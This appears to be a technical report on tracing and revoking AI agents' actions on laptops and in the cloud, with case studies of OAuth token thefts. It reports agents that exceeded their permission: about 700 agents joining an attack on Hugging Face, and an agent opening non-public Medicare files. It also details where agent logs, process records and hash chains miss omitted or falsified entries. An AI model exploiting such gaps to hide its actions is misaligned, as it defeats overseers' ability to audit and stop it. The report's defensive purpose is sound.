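P's software is the least reliable of the three systems that hold parts of the record, because it runs on Ana's laptop under her account. Yet the laptop sometimes has the only evidence of what P did. For example, if P deletes a file from a synced folder, the sync program detects the change and deletes the cloud copy with Ana's login, so the file service logs a deletion by Ana. P never presents a token to the service, so an actor claim can't identify P as the source of the deletion.

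### What the laptop records when P runs as Ana

An operating system decides what a program may do mainly from the account the program runs under. On Windows, a program inherits the permissions of the account that starts it (IlSoftware.it, *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*), and so does any PowerShell or Python process that an agent launches. Windows receives a request to delete a file from Ana's account whether Ana or P made it.

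Process records can still tell them apart. Security software can log each process with its command, its start time and the process that started it. If Ana types a delete command, the record leads straight from her terminal to the command. If P runs it, the agent's program appears in between:

```text
terminal > agent-p > powershell > Remove-Item Reports\draft-3
```

An organisation usually has to turn on logging this detailed. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) announced that Windows would soon include the functions of Sysmon, a tool that logs activity in detail. Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security software can also connect process, file and network activity inside a Linux container to the Windows machine running the container.

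Process records can't distinguish Ana's actions from P's when both use the same process. If P operates Ana's browser, for example, the log shows only the browser. The records may also omit P's role in starting an action. If P creates a scheduled job, the scheduler starts the command later, and if P uses a tool server that is already running to delete the file, the record shows the tool server. None of these records includes Ana's instruction.

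Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a partial remedy for coding agents, which run in the user's own session. Windows can tag their processes and tokens "for attribution". Microsoft also says Entra "will help" distinguish the agents' actions from a person's, which suggests that the Entra feature isn't ready.

### A separate Windows account for the agent

A clearer solution is to give the agent its own account on the laptop. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced such accounts with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in ordinary programs. These accounts are local to the device and separate from the agent's user accounts in Entra ID. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in her own session. The agent's programs run under its account, so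 Windows can record that account instead of Ana's.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes what an agent can reach from this workspace:

| Resource | The agent's access |
|---|---|
| Ana's desktop | Limited view |
| Her Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders | Read and write, though newer preview versions ask Ana first by default |
| The rest of her user folder | Limited |
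| Programs installed for all users | Yes, by default |
| Folders open to every signed-in user | Yes |

This arrangement should also keep the agent away from most of the saved logins described earlier, which are usually elsewhere in the user's folder.

The feature is off by default, and only an administrator of the device can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the machine. In the newer preview versions, Ana can choose for each agent whether Windows always allows access to the six folders, asks every time or never allows it. Turning the feature off withdraws agents' access to the folders. For companies, Microsoft announced a public preview of policies for managing the workspace centrally, and said administrators could observe agents' actions with their usual account and event-log tools.

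Microsoft acknowledged that on some company machines, Windows failed to remove profiles created for agent accounts after the agent's program had closed. A leftover profile folder therefore doesn't prove that an agent is still running.

The agent workspace was still a preview in December 2025, but Microsoft has since released a broader system that can also use separate accounts. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presented an early version of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which enforce limits on an agent's files and network access. IlSoftware.it dates their general release to 7 October 2026. The system has several kinds of container, and the choice affects attribution:

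- A session container runs the agent under a separate Windows account. Microsoft says Windows attributes all its activity to that account, which can have either a local identifier or one from Entra ID.
- A process container is faster and works within the user's own environment. Microsoft recommends this kind for coding agents, and GitHub's Copilot CLI uses it.

The agents that developers are most likely to run on a laptop may therefore get the weaker separation. A local identifier also applies only on that laptop, so an administrator needs a record that connects it to "agent-p" in the cloud directory.

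Process containers on Windows can produce activity reports, but other kinds of container can't, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. One mode blocks and lists forbidden operations, and another lists them without blocking them. Based on Clubic's description, neither mode would list a deletion that the rules permit. Clubic says that central control through Intune, Microsoft's device management product, and the separation of human and agent actions through Entra are still to come. The containers protect only programs whose developers have adopted them. Codex already uses them, and Claude Code is due to follow.

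Tool servers can also run under separate accounts. Microsoft requires a contained Model Context Protocol server to be a packaged Windows program, so a developer would have to convert a server distributed as a script.

Giving the agent a separate account on the laptop doesn't ensure that cloud records attribute its changes in synced folders correctly. If the agent deletes a file from Documents and Ana's sync program copies the deletion to the cloud, the laptop can record the agent's account while the cloud service still records Ana.

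Linux can label an agent's processes without giving the agent another account. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, describes Guardian Shell, which starts each agent in its own control group, a kernel feature for grouping processes. New processes normally start in their parent's group. Guardian Shell enforces separate rules for each group and needs no changes to the agent's code, which is an advantage over MXC. A log that includes the group can identify P even though the account is Ana's, but many logs contain only the account. The label is also lost when the agent sends a request to a program outside the group, so the tool-server problem remains.

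### Logs that the agent writes itself

An operating system can record that P deleted a file but not that Ana had told P to tidy a folder. P's own software can record both. *Audit*, a page in Microsoft's documentation for an agent called Entrabot, describes such a log. Each entry contains the time, the agent's identifier, the action, the resource, the outcome and one of three labels. "Agent" means Entrabot used its own account, "delegated-human" means it used a person's token, and "none" means the identity was unknown. The "delegated-human" label describes only the credential, so it doesn't show that the person chose the action.

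Entrabot writes a "pending" log entry before each file call to Microsoft Graph and a "success" or "failure" entry afterwards. If the program crashes in between, an investigator who finds the lone "pending" entry knows to check whether the file still exists.

The model can also call a logging tool to record its deliberations. These entries may explain an action better than any other log, but they are weaker evidence. The model must call the tool before it acts, and the outcome defaults to "success", so an action that later fails can be logged as a success. The tool also has no setting for the label, so the logging function uses its default, "agent". An action taken with Ana's token could therefore get the wrong label unless other code corrects it.

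Entrabot's instructions forbid sensitive actions if the log can't record them. But the logging function doesn't enforce this rule, so the code that performs each action has to. A developer might forget the check, and a model manipulated by a malicious email might not call the logging tool. The log is also an ordinary file in the user's home folder, which other programs running under her account can usually edit. Microsoft's claim that the log "proves the agent (not the human) performed each action" is therefore too strong.

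### Joining the records of one action

Tracing an action from the laptop to the cloud requires each system along the way to record shared identifiers. The task identifier, run-52, is not enough, so P's software also has to give each call its own request identifier. The gateway logs both identifiers and passes them to the file service, which copies them into its log entry. If the gateway creates a new request identifier, it has to log the old and new ones together.

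Suppose P asks the gateway to delete a draft. The administrator expects four entries: P's request, the gateway's decision, the service's deletion and P's record of the result. She finds three:

```text
laptop   14:20:05  run-52  r-81  agent-p  delete draft-3  pending
service  14:20:07  run-52  r-81  ana      delete draft-3  completed
laptop   14:20:08  run-52  r-81  agent-p  delete draft-3  success
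```

The identifiers match, and the service's line is good evidence that the deletion happened 20 minutes after the revocation. The best evidence that P made the call would have been a gateway entry, because the gateway checks P's credential, but that entry is missing. The service recorded only Ana's identity and copied the identifiers from the request. Another program running under Ana's account could have written both laptop lines.

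The service may have recorded the call's source address and credential. If they belong to the gateway, the gateway probably forwarded the call and then lost its log entry. If they belong to the laptop, the call bypassed the gateway, and blocking P there would not have stopped it.

Other gaps need different checks:

| Missing entry | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| P's request | Another copy of P made the call, or somebody deleted the entry | The caller's address and other devices |
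| The gateway's decision | The call bypassed the gateway, or its log failed | The address and credential at the service |
| The service's deletion | The call failed, or data logging was off | Whether the file still exists |
| P's result | P stopped before it could write the entry | The service's log |

Accurate clocks help put the entries in order. If one clock can be wrong by *a* seconds and another by *b*, the order of two entries is certain only when their timestamps differ by more than *a* + *b*. If a laptop clock may be five seconds off and a service clock one second off, the timestamps must differ by more than six seconds. The first two lines above are only two seconds apart, so their timestamps don't prove that the request came first. An agent making four calls a second could make 24 calls in six seconds. Liu and colleagues required all 16 machines in their Keycloak experiment to stay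 within 10 milliseconds, but a laptop that has just woken from sleep may be much further off.

The administrator also needs a rule for missing entries, which she should set before looking at the evidence. She can list the entries each kind of action should produce and allow time for the slowest log to arrive. She then marks an action "confirmed" if every entry is present and they agree, "conflicting" if they disagree, and "incomplete" if one is missing. She would mark the deletion of draft-3 "incomplete", although the service's entry is enough to establish that the file is gone.

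Liu and colleagues' monitor follows similar rules. It fixes the expected gateways and calls in advance and does not close the observation period early. It accepts an exact copy of a record but rejects a record that conflicts with one it already has.

Microsoft describes a view that combines records from four products for agents running on cloud computers it rents out. Agent 365 provides the user's prompt and the agent's task, Entra the sign-ins, Defender the security events, and Purview the access to data. This would put Ana's instruction beside P's actions, but an outside service such as her project-tracking tool would still have to supply its own entries.

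### A proposed architecture for audit records

Organisations that want to join their records need to agree on what each record contains. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common structure. In one of its examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Her agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. To find out which agent made the mistake, she needs to compare what each agent was told with what it did.

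The draft has four types of record, which correspond to intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. Every record has a trace identifier for the whole piece of work and a parent identifier for the event that led to it. Ana's case might produce these records, all with the same trace identifier:

| Time | Type | Record | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:30 | Interaction | int-1 | None | Ana tells P to tidy the Reports folder |
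| 13:31 | Authorisation transition | auth-1 | int-1 | Ana lets P change files |
| 13:45 | Delegation | del-1 | int-1 | P lets X read files until 14:10 |
| 14:00 | Authorisation transition | auth-2 | auth-1 | The administrator withdraws P's permission |
| 14:20 | Action | act-1 | int-1 | P deletes draft-3 for Ana |

An auditor can work out what P was allowed to do at any moment by replaying the authorisation records in order. Here the records show that P had no permission left at 14:20. The draft is meant for investigation afterwards and does not cover real-time enforcement.

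Ana's revocation is difficult to link to run-52 because the administrator acts in the cloud directory and may not know about the run or its trace identifier. For auth-2 to appear in the table, either the directory has to find every task that uses the grant, or the auditor has to join the records by the grant rather than the trace identifier.

Kühlewind and Birkholz don't trust the agent to report honestly, so they want services to record requests as they arrive. But their draft is inconsistent about who writes the action records. In one passage the agent writes them, and in another they are written where the action takes effect, normally at the service or tool. An auditor needs to know which applies, since an agent's account of a deletion it performed is much weaker evidence than a record from the service or tool. In the draft's text, the user is also the subject of any token for the work,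 but in its sample token the subject is the agent. The field names are placeholders, so later versions may resolve this.

The architecture offers two optional safeguards, attestation and a transparency log. Attestation gives evidence of which software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. A transparency log is an append-only public or shared register that issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed.

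The draft of 7 September 2026 is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, and it expires on 11 March 2027. It lists most of the detailed formats as future work.

### Detecting altered and missing entries

A hash chain is a simple way to make changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each new fingerprint in the chain depends on both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

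*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

In a toy version, the numbers 12, 45 and 30 represent three entries. The fingerprint starts at zero, and each step multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the next entry and keeps the last two digits.

| What happens to the log | Successive fingerprints | Final fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 29, 33 | 33 |
| Somebody changes 45 to 46 | 12, 30, 40 | 40 |
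| Somebody removes 45 | 12, 14 | 14 |
| Somebody swaps 45 and 30 | 12, 14, 43 | 43 |

An auditor who knows that the final fingerprint was 33 can detect all three changes. A two-digit fingerprint is easy to forge, so real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find different entries with the same fingerprint.

The chain can't show that an entry is missing if P never wrote it. If P deletes the file and never writes entry 45, the log contains only entries 12 and 30, its correct final fingerprint is 14, and every check succeeds. A false entry also passes if P writes it at the time of the action.

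Someone who controls the laptop can change an old entry and recalculate everything after it. To make such changes detectable, P's software has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to another party, such as a transparency log. If it does so once a minute and P makes four calls a second, someone could still rewrite up to 240 recent entries unnoticed.

Receipts from the receiving service can reveal calls that P never logged. Suppose the file service signs a numbered receipt for each of P's calls, with the request identifier and the action. If the service has issued receipts 1, 2 and 3 but P's log covers only calls 1 and 3, the auditor knows that P left out call 2. The service should send the receipts to the auditor as well as to P, because P could discard them. The auditor also needs to ask the service for the latest receipt number, or she won't notice if the last receipt is missing.

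This method can't cover a file that exists only on the laptop, because no outside service receives a call. It also fails if the service doesn't cooperate. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among everyone involved.

### What detailed logs reveal about people

The records that explain an agent's action also contain a lot about its user. Prompts can be confidential, and a shared trace identifier lets anyone with the logs follow a person's work from one service to another. Process records on a laptop cover everything Ana runs herself, so an employer could monitor her with a system installed to watch P. A separate agent account helps because the employer can collect detailed records for that account alone.

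Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a transparency log should hold only a fingerprint of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere under tighter control. Anyone who can read the log can still see that an interaction took place and when. They can also work out a short text such as "approved" by comparing its fingerprint with those of likely words, so the software should add a random secret value to the text before calculating the fingerprint.

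They also propose using different identifiers for different services, or encrypting an identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it. When work leaves a company, an opaque code can replace the list of people and agents involved, and the company keeps the key. These measures protect Ana from outside observers but slow an investigation, because someone has to obtain the key before joining the records. If the company deletes the key too early, nobody can join the records.

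### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

NIST, the US standards agency, is still collecting ideas. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a way that resists tampering and that others can verify, how to link each action to a person's authorisation, and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action. The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026.

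The paper is a plan for a possible demonstration project, so it does not require anyone to keep logs. It focuses on agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The first stage might therefore not cover Ana's sub-agent at another provider.

The EU AI Act's main logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

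An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

An agent that tidies Ana's reports would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. It doesn't expressly require every entry to identify both the delegating user and the agent, so a company that wants to know who deleted a file has to specify those fields itself.

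## What recent incidents show about revocation and attribution

In two recent incidents, people had given an AI product access to their organisations' accounts, and an attacker stole the OAuth tokens from the product's maker. The attacker used the tokens directly, so the AI software didn't misbehave. But much like Ana's administrator, the affected companies had to find every credential, cancel it and work out from the logs who had used it.

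### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep customer records. An administrator at each customer logged in to Salesforce and authorised the connection, and Drift stored the resulting tokens in its own Amazon cloud environment.

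*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), published for Google's threat intelligence group, gives the main dates of the break-in. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which collects the company's notices, adds its earlier history.

| Stage | Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Unknown, and different for each customer | An administrator connected Drift to the company's Salesforce account |
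| Break-in | From 22 March | The attacker entered Salesloft's GitHub account and later Drift's Amazon environment |
| Theft | Unknown | The attacker copied customers' OAuth tokens |
| Misuse | 8 August to at least 18 August | The attacker exported data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| Detection | 20 August | Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift |
| Revocation | 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens for Salesforce |
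| Notice | From 22 August | Affected customers began to receive warnings |

Revocation was quick once someone noticed the problem. In its first notice, which Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates to 20 August, Salesloft announced that it had detected the issue that day and had already revoked the connections. By then the attacker had been using the tokens for 12 days, and the last known data theft had happened two days earlier. It is unclear who noticed first, because Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) credits the company's own security teams.

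The earliest direct warning on record went to HackerOne, a security company, on 22 August, according to the tracking site *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and Workday, which sells business software, learned of the problem on 23 August.

The revocation of 20 August covered only Salesforce, but Drift also connected to other services. Salesloft at first assured customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection that they were not affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, about 19 days after their first known misuse and eight days after the first revocation. The search company Elastic had received no warning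 that it was affected, but it checked and found one email account exposed through Drift Email.

Salesloft also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce on the day it revoked the tokens. Anyone who did so gave new tokens to a product whose systems the attacker had recently broken into. None of the notices reports the theft of a reissued token, but Mandiant, the Google company that investigated for Salesloft, says the intrusion ended on 5 September. Salesforce ended this risk for its customers on 28 August by disabling Drift's connection. It would have been safer to reconnect only after investigators had secured Drift's token storage.

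Later on 28 August, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's other products as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no sign of misuse there. Salesforce restored the connection on 7 September, but customers had to reconcile their data with Salesloft's staff before synchronisation could restart, according to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). During the disconnection, Salesloft's own AI agents could not fetch new Salesforce records, but they kept using the data they had already copied.

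### Which credentials the Drift revocation missed

| Credential | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|
| Drift's OAuth tokens for Salesforce | Salesforce and Salesloft for all customers, or each customer for itself |
| Drift Email's OAuth tokens | Google |
| API keys that customers had given to Drift | The customer, at the service that issued the key |
| Keys and passwords in the stolen records | The customer or the service that issued them |

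Salesloft replaced the keys that Drift used to identify itself as an OAuth client. According to Clari/Salesloft, this invalidated all affected OAuth tokens for every customer. Salesloft could not do the same for API keys, so customers had to find their connected services in Drift's settings and revoke the key at each one. Salesloft published instructions for this between 26 and 28 August, about a week after the first revocation.

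The last row of the table was probably the attacker's main target. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker wanted credentials and had searched the exported data for Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People had typed such secrets into support requests that their companies stored in Salesforce. Cancelling Drift's tokens had no effect on these secrets.

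At Cloudflare, the attacker looked around on 9 August and copied data between 12 and 17 August (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*). The stolen text contained 104 working Cloudflare API tokens (Hackread, *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce*). Cloudflare replaced them and found no suspicious use of them. It had received its warning on 23 August, so the attacker could have held some of these tokens for 11 days before Cloudflare knew to look for them. Cloudflare also disabled the account Drift had used, revoked its client credentials and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions (Decipher, *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach*, 2025).

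### How the logs separated the attacker from Drift

The stolen tokens were genuine, so the attacker's calls appeared in Salesforce's logs as activity by Drift's connection. Three other details helped investigators distinguish the attacker's calls from Drift's own.

The source address was the most useful clue. Drift's real traffic came from a published set of network addresses, so Clari/Salesloft told customers to treat as suspect any successful connection that used a Drift token and came from another address. Google and Salesloft also listed 20 addresses that the attacker had used, 18 of which were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

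Another clue was the user agent, a short text that a program sends to identify itself. One of the attacker's programs sent "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which was easy to search for. Others sent the default names of common Python tools, which harmless software also sends. This field can contain any text, so a more careful attacker could have copied Drift's user agent.

The third clue was the pattern of queries. The attacker counted the records in several categories and then exported them in bulk. It deleted its query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues found that this left the logs intact. They advised customers to review the log events that record each query and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attacker had run.

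Checking the source IP address could have stopped the attack as well as revealed it. According to Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep*, the attacker targeted companies that accepted connections only from approved addresses but extracted no Salesforce data from them. Like binding a token to one device, this restriction limits where a stolen token can be used, even before anyone notices the theft. It might have failed if the attacker had sent its calls from inside Drift's own environment.

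### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Context.ai is a small AI company that released AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents could create documents and, with a user's permission, act in the user's other applications. The dates come from Vercel's bulletin (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

| Stage | Date | What happened |
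|---|---|---|
| Consent | Between June 2025 and March 2026 | A Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions |
| Theft | March 2026 or shortly before | The attacker probably copied OAuth tokens from Context.ai's Amazon environment |
| First misuse | Unknown | The attacker used a token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace |
| Detection | March 2026 at Context.ai, unknown at Vercel | Context.ai found the break-in but not the theft of the tokens |
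| Revocation | Unknown | Neither company gives a date |
| Notice | 19 April 2026 | Both companies published statements and contacted affected customers |

Context.ai responded to the break-in by hiring investigators, informing one customer and shutting down the Amazon environment and the product. It doesn't mention revoking the users' tokens. If it didn't revoke them, stolen tokens could have kept working after the shutdown, just as keys copied from a laptop can keep working after the laptop is wiped. A standard OAuth revocation request has to include the token, so a company that deletes its tokens before revoking them may have no simple way to revoke them afterwards.

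Context.ai didn't realise until 19 April, after Vercel had sent it information, that the attacker had probably taken tokens. Vercel wasn't a customer, so it had little reason to expect a warning from Context.ai in March. The grant existed because one Vercel employee had used a work account to approve a product for their own use. Context.ai partly blames Vercel's settings, which appear to have let the employee grant broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace. Context.ai has an obvious interest in making this point, but a rule requiring an administrator to approve new applications would probably have prevented the grant.

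The employee or a Google Workspace administrator could have revoked the grant at any time, and so could Google, as it had with Drift Email. After the first misuse, revoking the grant might not have been enough. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Each step could have created new sessions that didn't depend on the original token, so access to each account had to be revoked separately.

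In those systems, the attacker read customers' environment variables, which often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker decrypted variables without this mark. Vercel told customers to replace all secrets stored in unmarked variables and warned that deleting a project or account would not make those secrets safe. One employee's approval of an AI product led to key replacements at other companies, some of which may not have known of Context.ai.

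The logs were less helpful than in the Drift case. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application and advised other organisations to check for it. They could use it to find out whether anyone had approved the product, but not whether Context.ai or the thief had made a particular call. However, any use of the identifier after Context.ai closed the product would be suspicious, because the legitimate application should have stopped making calls by then.

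After the attacker moved into the employee's accounts, even that identifier may have disappeared from the log entries. Vercel searched its logs of network requests and environment variable reads. It found a few more accounts affected by the incident, and a few others that an attacker had apparently compromised separately. Vercel hasn't explained which fields it used to distinguish the two groups. It declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026, 180 days after its first notice, according to its dated copy of the bulletin.

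### How long each stage took

| Interval | Salesloft Drift | Vercel and Context.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to theft | Unknown | At most about 10 months |
| Theft to first misuse | Unknown | Unknown |
| First misuse to revocation | 12 days for Salesforce, about 19 for Google mail | Unknown |
| Detection to revocation | Less than a day, according to Salesloft | Unknown |
| Revocation to first known direct warning | 2 days | Unknown |
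| First misuse to first known direct warning | 14 days | At least 9 days, if one early report is correct |

The early report in the last row comes from a single Vercel customer, who learned on 10 April that a key had leaked. Trend Micro, a security company, included the report in its analysis. Context.ai found the break-in sometime in March and recognised the token theft on 19 April, 19 to 49 days later.

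We can't measure the exposure window in either case, because nobody has published when a service last accepted a stolen token after the decision to revoke it. In the Drift case, the window probably made little difference. The attacker used the Salesforce tokens for 12 days before the revocation, so another hour of access would have added only about 0.3%. Shorter access tokens would not have helped much either, because the attacker also had refresh tokens.

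The exposure window still matters for agents. Ana's administrator knows at 14:00 that she wants to stop P, so nearly all the damage she can still prevent falls within the window. When nobody has noticed a theft, however, address restrictions and alerts on unusual calls can save far more time than faster revocation.

### Agents that acted without a user's permission

Two other incidents in 2026 are relevant only to attribution. In both, no user had delegated the access, so there was no user grant to revoke and no delegating user to identify.

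According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined the agents' records. In its report of August 2026, it counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR could use the records to distinguish those agents from the roughly 500 others, which it could not have done from the company's name alone.

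The other incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, between 44 and 74 days later. An investigation that starts so late needs logs from both sides that go back at least that far.

In the Drift and Vercel incidents, the records identified an application that people had approved, and investigators had to work out that someone else was using its access. In this incident, the difficulty was connecting an outside system's records to the agents' operator. An actor claim would not have solved either problem, because it can't reveal that a thief is using a copied token, and no such claim exists when nobody has delegated anything.

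### How far these cases can be generalised

Published incidents are a selected sample. A company that notices a stolen token within minutes and cancels it may have nothing to announce, which would make typical revocations look slower than they are. Thefts that nobody discovers are also missing, and they would have the longest intervals. Four incidents can't show how often either happens, or how quickly an average organisation can cut off an agent.

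The companies involved wrote most of the accounts of these incidents, and each had reasons to limit its share of the blame. Salesforce described unauthorised access to data from "a small number" of its customers, while Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. These statements give very different impressions of the scale, though both may be accurate, since an organisation can be potentially affected without losing data.

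Dates in early incident reports can be badly wrong. Trend Micro first dated the start of the Context.ai intrusion to around June 2024, a year before AI Office Suite existed, and later corrected it to about February 2026. Salesloft's own notices give both 26 and 28 August as the date it hired Mandiant.

The two thefts more strongly support a narrower conclusion: in both, cancelling the AI product's own tokens left other working credentials behind, including some belonging to people who had never used the product. The thefts are weaker evidence about an agent that misbehaves while running, because an outsider with stolen tokens has no scheduled jobs or sub-agents inside the customer's systems that an administrator could list and stop.
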